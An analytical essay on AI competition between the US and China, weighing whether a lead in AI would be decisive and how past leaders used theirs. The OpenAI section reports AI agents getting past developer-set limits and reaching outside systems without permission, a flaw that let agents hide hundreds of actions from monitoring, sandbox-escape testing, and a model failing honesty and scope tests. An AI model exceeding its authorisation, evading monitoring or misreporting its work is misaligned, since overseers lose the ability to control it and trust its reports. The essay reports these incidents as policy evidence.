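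Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the arrangement could fail. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence would also be temporary, since better algorithms could eventually let developers do without large data centres. And a state that relied on AI to defeat an enemy's projects might train that AI to seek power, which would make loss of control more likely.

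Barnett and Scher identify a further problem with security. Projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, yet open enough for rival states to see what was happening and sabotage it. They compare this situation with three others:

| Situation | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Off Switch, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
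| An American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe by default. A halt would deserve its low ratings only if governments could enforce it, and they give even their preferred option a medium risk of harmful lock-in.

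The danger of sabotage is a good reason not to rely on it as a permanent substitute for an agreement. But it doesn't support racing, because a country that races gives its rivals the strongest reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to cause nuclear war, and there is no good evidence to settle the question. They see deterrence at best as a way to gain time for cooperation, and a government that used it this way would need to keep talking to the rival it was threatening.

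## Would a lead be decisive, and would it last?

For a lead in AI to be decisive, its holder must turn better models into overwhelming power before its rivals catch up. This might happen in five main ways. AI could speed up AI research, break into computer networks, help design weapons, make a country much richer, or defeat a rival's nuclear forces.

### AI that speeds up AI research

People who expect a runaway lead usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, because a company with slightly better models could use them to widen its lead.

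Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's contribution has to grow faster than the difficulty does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how large the contribution must be for progress to keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
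2. how much research effort increases when models get better
3. how much better models get when algorithms improve.

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate, the second must then be greater than 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

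So far, each point Claude has gained on the index seems to have raised engineers' productivity by at most 9%. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit, and 16 gains of 9% compound to roughly a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the benefit per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

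Their result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. They mention another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times. Using that figure in the same formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a runaway has begun, but it is far from proof that one hasn't.

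The companies' own measures show AI doing much more of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code took half of a project's time, a model that wrote it instantly would only double the project's speed.

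Anthropic claims even less. It said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

A self-sustaining acceleration might also be too narrow to give anyone decisive power. AI could become extremely good at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without improving as quickly at running a factory or a military campaign. The acceleration could also reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a process already working at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

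Faster progress would not necessarily favour the leader either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when developers share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single developer's research is. Developers would then speed up together. The paper's model also implies that self-amplification can start before anybody notices an acceleration, so today's modest figures are only partly reassuring. But Cunningham and colleagues think that if one company kept its improvements to itself, a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power.

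### Cyber operations

To win a decisive advantage by hacking, a country would have to get into its rival's best-defended networks, stay there unnoticed, and do enough damage at the right moment that the rival could neither recover nor retaliate.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published some of the best evidence on how close AI is to this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. In February, AISI had estimated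 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

These are impressive results against easy targets. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, the model began with access to them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, the kind an army or missile force would have.

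Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and says the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But repairs also help attackers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from repairs that hadn't yet reached users.

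The first developer or state with a better hacking model can find security flaws that others can't, and it could do great harm while that lead lasts. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state's electricity grid would leave its missile submarines able to retaliate.

### Weapons and economic growth

A better model is useful in war only after someone has turned it into equipment or tactics. Anthropic expects AI to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI would extend to military technology generally. It also says that a government could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software that controls existing drones or finds flaws in networks, but much less so for a new missile, which needs testing and mass production.

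Suppose a weapon normally takes four years to design and six to test and produce. If AI made design ten times as fast and testing and production twice as fast, the programme would still take 3.4 years. A rival seven months behind in AI might field a similar weapon about seven months after the leader. The leader would have a real advantage until then, but would have to use it quickly.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues the opposite: technology has so far advanced slowly enough for countries to protect their nuclear forces in time, but automated military research could put one country years or even centuries ahead. It gives the hypothetical case of the United States having intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. If AI could speed up testing and production as much as design, which nobody has shown,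 the seven-month delay in the example might cover several generations of weapons.

Economic growth would take longer still. If two countries began with equal economies, and AI made one grow by 10% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would need more than ten years to become twice as large as the second, and the second would have to go without similar AI throughout. There is also little sign of such growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

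Wealth can pay for more chips and weapons, so it would strengthen every other route. But wealth alone doesn't let one country dictate to another that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, but the United States has not been able to make North Korea disarm.

### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

Anyone claiming a decisive advantage over China or Russia has to account for nuclear retaliation. Deterrence rests on what Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, called second-strike capability, a country's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one.

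AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* sets out what an attacker would need to do to remove that capability:

- track the rival's submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes
- find mobile launchers, which China and Russia can disperse in a crisis, for long enough to hit them
- score an almost direct hit on every hardened silo
- shoot down whatever missiles survive.

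AI could help with all four. The blogger pimpale suggests in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could produce better submarine detection, more accurate missiles and better missile defences.

The standard is extremely high, though. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. On average three would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, its chance of missing each weapon could be no more than about 1 in 2,850. In practice the misses would come in groups, because a single undetected submarine can carry a dozen or more missiles. Missile defences might stop a few survivors, but the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and it would be risking its cities on systems that had never worked together in a war.

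The rival would also respond, perhaps by building more launchers, using decoys, or changing how its submarines hide. The attacker would need to develop and deploy everything on the list before those measures took effect. An American government seeking a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense would have to be able to do this against both Russia and China.

A failed attempt to gain a decisive advantage could still be very dangerous. Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed when they are more confident they can retaliate. A country that feared losing its deterrent might let computers decide when to launch. The country in the lead would then face a greater risk of nuclear war without gaining the power to dictate terms.

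A rival's nuclear weapons would not stop a leader in AI from spying on that rival, taking its export markets, or dominating countries that have no nuclear weapons and no protector. These would be major advantages, but they fall short of what "decisive" implies.

### How far ahead is the United States?

American developers have built every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The index is probably the best single measure of the gap, because it rates both countries' models on one scale over several years.

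The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as good as an American model released eight months earlier. The centre also claimed that the gap was widening. The Decoder replied that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that the centre had a political agenda.

Other reports describe the two countries as nearly level. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the US lead on the LiveBench benchmark at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The best Anthropic model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. When both models answer most questions correctly, their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on harder ones.

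The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between them means very little. At current rating levels, 2.7% is about 40 points, which implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but it could be more noticeable on tasks that most users don't give a chatbot, such as a week's research.

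People also confuse the gap between countries with the gap between open-weight and closed models, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months on average since January 2026. This gap measures how soon anyone can download a model close to the best, so it matters for terrorism and crime as well as for competition with China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned in late November that China's lag could reach nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. The nine-month figure started from an estimate for open-weight models, so it isn't a reliable measure of the gap between countries, although the pressures the article describes are real.

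The American advantage is much larger in resources than in models. The table combines figures from The Next Web, Bogaart and colleagues, and Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), which cites a Goldman Sachs projection.

| Resource | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 7 |
| Projected 2026 capital spending by the largest technology companies | $764 billion | $102 billion | About 7.5 |
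| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | About 23 |

The last ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese government funds. Chinese developers also have less revenue to spend. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

China's other strengths don't seem to make up for its shortage of chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so stories about Chinese researchers going home are misleading.

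The lead has thus lasted for more than three years, but it has not kept growing. The leading country has many times its rival's resources, yet it has stayed about seven months ahead, largely because followers can learn from what the leader has already done. That could change if leading companies kept their best models for their own research. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they would understate the lead of a company with a much better private model.

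### The arithmetic of a lead

AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every four months since late 2024. If this continues, we can convert a lead in months into a difference in task length. The last column shows what would happen if progress were twice as fast.

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
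|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 4,096 times |

If the follower's best model could complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, the model of a leader four months ahead could complete 32-hour tasks. A 12-month lead would raise that to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, and a 24-month lead, the top of the range Anthropic wants, would raise it to 1,024 hours, or about half a working year. The blogger scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such a gap matters because it "changes who controls the future".

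A lead might be decisive, but none of these factors measures military power. A model that completes tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as good at finding submarines or eight times as fast at building missiles. The estimates come mostly from software tasks and describe what one copy of a model can do. The military effect would also depend on how many copies a country's chips can run and on the enemy's defences.

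Many military tasks also have a threshold. If an attack on a certain network takes an expert 20 hours, a model that can handle 32-hour tasks may succeed, and one that can handle 1,024-hour tasks gains little on that network. If finding every submarine is beyond both countries' models, the ratio between the models' capabilities makes no difference. The leader has an advantage from when its models cross an important threshold until its rival's do. With a seven-month lead, that period lasts about seven months, plus any difference in how quickly the two armed forces put the models to use.

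If progress sped up, AI developers would cross more capability thresholds in the same period. This is the best argument that a lead of several months, which has not been decisive so far, could become decisive. The argument holds only if the leader speeds up and the follower does not.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment on AI research would randomly assign different generations of a model to similar teams and measure how much progress each team made. Cunningham and colleagues want such trials, and want companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. The case for a runaway lead would be much stronger if each new point on the capabilities index raised productivity by clearly more than the threshold, and by more at the leading company than at its rivals.

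For cyber operations, AISI is building simulations with active defenders. Repeated success by a model there would be far more worrying than success on a network with no defenders. Evaluators could also test the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, on the same unpublished tasks. For weapons and growth, researchers would need to measure the delay between a better model and a working weapon or a more productive economy.

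Measurements won't settle the policy argument unless governments also say how large a lead they need and what it is for. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

The most important number is the chance that one country could find and destroy all of another's nuclear weapons at once, and the public may never learn it. A government that could do this would hide it so that its rival didn't take precautions, and a government that couldn't might prefer to leave its rival unsure.

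## Have those in the lead used it for safety and for others?

Companies and governments that want a lead usually promise to use part of it to proceed more cautiously and to share the benefits. The promise requires no sacrifice until they are ahead, so the actions of those who have held a lead are better evidence. The best historical test is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, much longer than any AI developer's lead so far.

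### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States began its atomic monopoly by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ten months later, on June 14, 1946, it offered to give up its atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's appointee to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority must itself be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", because otherwise it might not recognise cheating. He was therefore proposing to transfer the American lead to an international body, an offer that no company or government has matched in AI.

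The order of the steps mattered as much as the terms:

1. Governments would agree on a charter for the authority, with penalties that no great power could veto.
2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
3. It would take over dangerous plants in stages, and the United States would release information and give up control of its own activities as each stage required.
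4. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its remaining know-how.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". The survey would have exposed Soviet resources early, while the United States would have given up little until the end and could have withdrawn before then. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

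Baruch had adapted the plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted for the State Department. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added punishments and made abolishing the veto his main demand. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could still act against it, by going to war as a last resort.

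Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with countries banning atomic weapons first and destroying existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Each side was asking the other to disarm or open up first and trust it to follow. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, later condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the Soviet government also argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its bombs to coerce everyone else.

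On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected the monopoly to last for many years. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have revealed Soviet plants as targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", and that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

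Historians disagree about whether the American offer to put atomic energy under international control was serious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan* calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control, while the historian Shane Maddock regards it as a propaganda ploy. The answer may depend on which version of the offer is meant. Oppenheimer and his colleagues seem to have believed that theirs could work, but Baruch would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise.

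The United States also deserves some credit for its restraint during its nuclear monopoly. It didn't start the preventive war that hawks wanted, and it didn't threaten one, although even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to make that threat. But the American public was tired of war, and the arsenal was far smaller than most people imagined, so it is hard to know how a country with more bombs and more willingness to fight would have behaved.

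### Atoms for Peace and the growing arsenal

The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but was still well ahead when President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the countries with atomic programmes give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The United States also supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries.

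These benefits also carried a risk. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had built and the United States had supplied with heavy water. A leader in a technology with military uses may have to choose between generosity and caution, as AI developers do when they decide whether to release a model for anyone to download.

Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew greatly. The figures up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the last figure comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads.

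| Year | American warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1961 | 22,229 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |

The US nuclear stockpile grew about 19-fold in the eight years after Eisenhower offered to use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. His proposal would barely have slowed this growth. He noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

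In *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989), Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl describe Eisenhower as sincerely wanting to reduce the nuclear danger and looking for a first step that Moscow might accept. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), treats the programme as psychological warfare, meant partly to calm public fear of the atom while the United States built its defence around nuclear weapons. The diary entry fits both accounts, since the offer could be sincere and also serve American interests.

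The growth of the arsenal is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because Eisenhower's intentions were not its only cause. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, attributes the growth to rivalry between the armed services, an exaggerated idea of what deterrence required, and the belief that technical superiority would bring security. One Army general told Congress that his service needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union eventually matched every major American advance, and each time it did, Americans looked for another. A leader's good intentions may therefore have little effect if the organisations under that leader all have reasons to want more.

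### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made more specific promises about caution than the United States made in 1946. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the pledge with public safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular risk reports.

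Anthropic's stated reason for changing its pledge was that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This is the replacement argument applied to pausing, and it may well be right. A company that accepts the argument is also more honest if it changes the pledge than if it leaves in place a promise it doesn't intend to honour.

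But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. The main change was that keeping the pledge had become more likely to require a sacrifice. The original pledge was valuable to outsiders because it applied regardless of what OpenAI or Google did, whereas the new version depends on their actions. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, much as the United States would have decided whether the control system was adequate before giving up its bombs.

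Anthropic has argued that a lead gives it time, but its new policy doesn't require it to pause unless that lead is large. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, he wanted companies to gain time by agreeing to coordinate, "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic came closer to using a lead for safety and for others in April 2026. It decided not to sell its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

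Of all the cases in AI, this one fits the promise best. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this while it was competing hard with OpenAI for business customers. The benefits also went well beyond its partners, because anyone who updates a browser or an operating system gets the repairs free, including people in countries that Anthropic won't serve.

Project Glasswing still had limits. Anthropic chose who would be protected first, and most of the large partners were American companies. The project restricted the model's release, but Anthropic could still use the model and train its successors. The head start was also short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon well ahead of the earlier trend in AISI's cyber tests too. A company with a few months' lead can use it to help defenders, but it can't keep a dangerous ability from others for long by withholding its own model.

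### OpenAI's pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026, after AI agents got past the limits developers had set and reached outside systems without permission. The first pause lasted two weeks and ended in August (Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The second pause followed an incident on September 20, and training resumed on October 1.

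During the second pause, OpenAI cut its models off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the web, and OpenAI disclosed it so that Brotli's developers could release a safe version. But earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators had not verified the repairs when OpenAI announced in October that training had resumed.

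OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's best model at some professional work, and much cheaper.

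These decisions show that a company can pause briefly even with a rival close behind. The two training pauses totaled about 25 days, and OpenAI was still competing for first place afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that a company can never pause alone without falling behind, although it doesn't extend to a pause of a year.

OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, officials and legislators were asking questions, and businesses don't want software that goes beyond its instructions. An airline that grounds a faulty fleet for three weeks is behaving responsibly, but it isn't giving up its place in the market. The same credit and reservation apply to Anthropic, which also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after its own incidents.

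### Who is owed a share of the benefits

Promises to share the benefits of AI are common, but few specify how much the promiser will give, to whom, and what happens if it breaks the promise. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues tried to fix this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They proposed that AI companies, long before becoming extremely rich, sign a binding contract to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, measured as a share of the world economy.

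Suppose a company signed a clause promising to pay out a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing until its profit passed $1.2 trillion, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made. At a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion. Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay, and fair because nobody yet knows who will win. But a company with a decisive advantage might be able to ignore a court that ordered it to pay. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

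OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped the returns of its first investors at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

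Which arrangement gives the nonprofit more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investors' returns were capped at $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake, not counting any extra shares. The new arrangement is therefore better for the public if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and probably worse if it gains the overwhelming advantage that the original cap was designed for.

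At the $1.25 trillion valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion, though selling new shares to investors reduces the percentage. The foundation has said it will begin by spending $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks, but it gave no deadline.

| Who made the commitment | What they committed | Who benefits | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 26% of its shares, held by the foundation | Charitable causes the foundation chooses | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
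| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their personal wealth | Causes they choose | Nobody outside, as far as is publicly known |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, as public benefit corporations | To balance profit against a public purpose | The public | Shareholders with large enough holdings |

The last column doesn't include the beneficiaries. Both companies promise to benefit humanity, which includes a farmer in Bangladesh, but she can't sue either company or vote for California's attorney general.

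Companies sometimes share a great deal without having promised to. In 2022 Google DeepMind published structures for over 200 million proteins, predicted by its AlphaFold system, which researchers everywhere can use for free. It shared less of a later version, AlphaFold 3. It withheld the code when it described the system in May 2024, and six months later released it for academic use only. By then a sister company was using the technology to design drugs. Companies can cut back on voluntary sharing when what they share becomes commercially valuable.

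Governments have bound themselves to even less. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a legal duty to give other countries a fixed share of the gains from AI. The models that Chinese companies have released for free can't be taken back, but no Chinese company has to release its next one. Governments can also tax AI companies, and taxes are far easier to enforce than pledges, but the money goes mainly to the countries where the companies already are.

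Even a treaty might not make a leading state keep its promises. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the United States and other nuclear powers promised to help other members use nuclear energy peacefully and to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested dozens of nuclear weapons, sued the United States for breaking the disarmament promise. An American appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges could not enforce that promise. The American nuclear stockpile did fall by 88% between 1967 and 2023, to 3,748 warheads, but about two-thirds of that reduction came after the Berlin Wall fell and rivalry with the Soviet Union eased.

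### What a few short leads can show

These cases are too few and too different to support a general rule. A government facing Stalin had reasons to keep its lead that an American company competing with another American company does not have. Companies may also have delayed models without announcing it, in which case they were more cautious than the public record shows.

Still, the size of the lead doesn't seem to have determined who slowed down. The United States had a four-year lead and kept making bombs throughout it. OpenAI had a close rival and stopped twice because something had gone wrong. This counts modestly against the claim that a longer lead would produce more caution. A long lead would allow a long pause, but the leader would also need a reason to pause, and so far accidents have been a stronger reason than spare time.

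Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that nobody has tested it in AI. Rivals have been only months behind, so any company that stopped for a year would probably have lost its lead. The absence of long pauses therefore doesn't prove that a company with a three-year lead would refuse to pause.

The record on sharing is better if we don't count sharing the lead itself. Leaders have helped people they owed nothing by sharing software repairs, research reactors and protein structures, but in each case they kept whatever had put them ahead. Baruch did offer to hand over the lead, but his terms let the US government keep its bombs until it was satisfied that other countries had complied.

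The evidence would be more convincing if a leader delayed a model before an accident forced it to, continued the delay for longer than repairs required, and let outsiders check that work had stopped. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could do the checking.

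## How companies and states differ as claimants to act for humanity

Companies and governments make similar promises to humanity, but different people can hold them to account. Voters can remove an elected government, while owners, judges and regulators can stop a company. The main check on authoritarian rulers is their own colleagues. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual companies and states vary.

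| | AI companies | Democratic states | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they say will benefit | Humanity, or "everyone" | Their own citizens, then allies, sometimes everyone | Their own nation, and all countries that want AI |
| Rival they name | Less careful companies, and China | Authoritarian states, mainly China | Would-be monopolists, mainly the United States |
| Source of authority | Ownership, contracts, expertise | Elections and law | Control of the state, and a claim to represent the nation |
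| Who can remove or overrule them | Boards, large shareholders, courts, governments | Voters, legislatures, courts | Rivals inside the ruling group |
| Force they can use | None of their own, but they can refuse service | Police, armies, sanctions | The same, with fewer legal limits |
| What binds their promises | Charters, contracts, company law | Constitutions, statutes, treaties | Treaties and self-interest |
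| What they gain | Profit and influence | Security, growth, votes | Security, growth, a firmer hold on power |

### The claims of companies

The best case for companies begins with the fact that governments put their own citizens first, while a company can serve a nurse in Lagos on the same terms as one in Ohio. A company also usually understands its own models better than any ministry does, and it can't tax, conscript or imprison anybody. It depends on investors, staff, chip suppliers and customers, who can all withdraw, so in theory it can't succeed without many people's willing support.

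But knowing how a model behaves doesn't settle how much danger other people should accept. An engineer may calculate that a bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing, but that doesn't entitle her to send strangers across it. Nor does a company's worldwide mission give it a duty to everyone in the world. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025, and the nurse in Lagos could do very little if it stopped serving Nigeria. A company with a decisive advantage might also no longer need the people whose cooperation restrains it now.

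### The claims of states

A democratic government has a mandate from voters who could have chosen someone else. It has a public duty to them, and courts can overrule it. It can also make every developer in the country follow the same safety rule, which no company can do alone. But its mandate ends at the border, and the United States, for example, has only about 4% of the world's people.

China's leaders have a weaker claim to speak even for their own citizens, because people who risk prison for organising an opposition can't meaningfully authorise a government. This is true despite the leaders' real achievements, which include rapidly rising living standards and plans that last longer than an elected politician's term.

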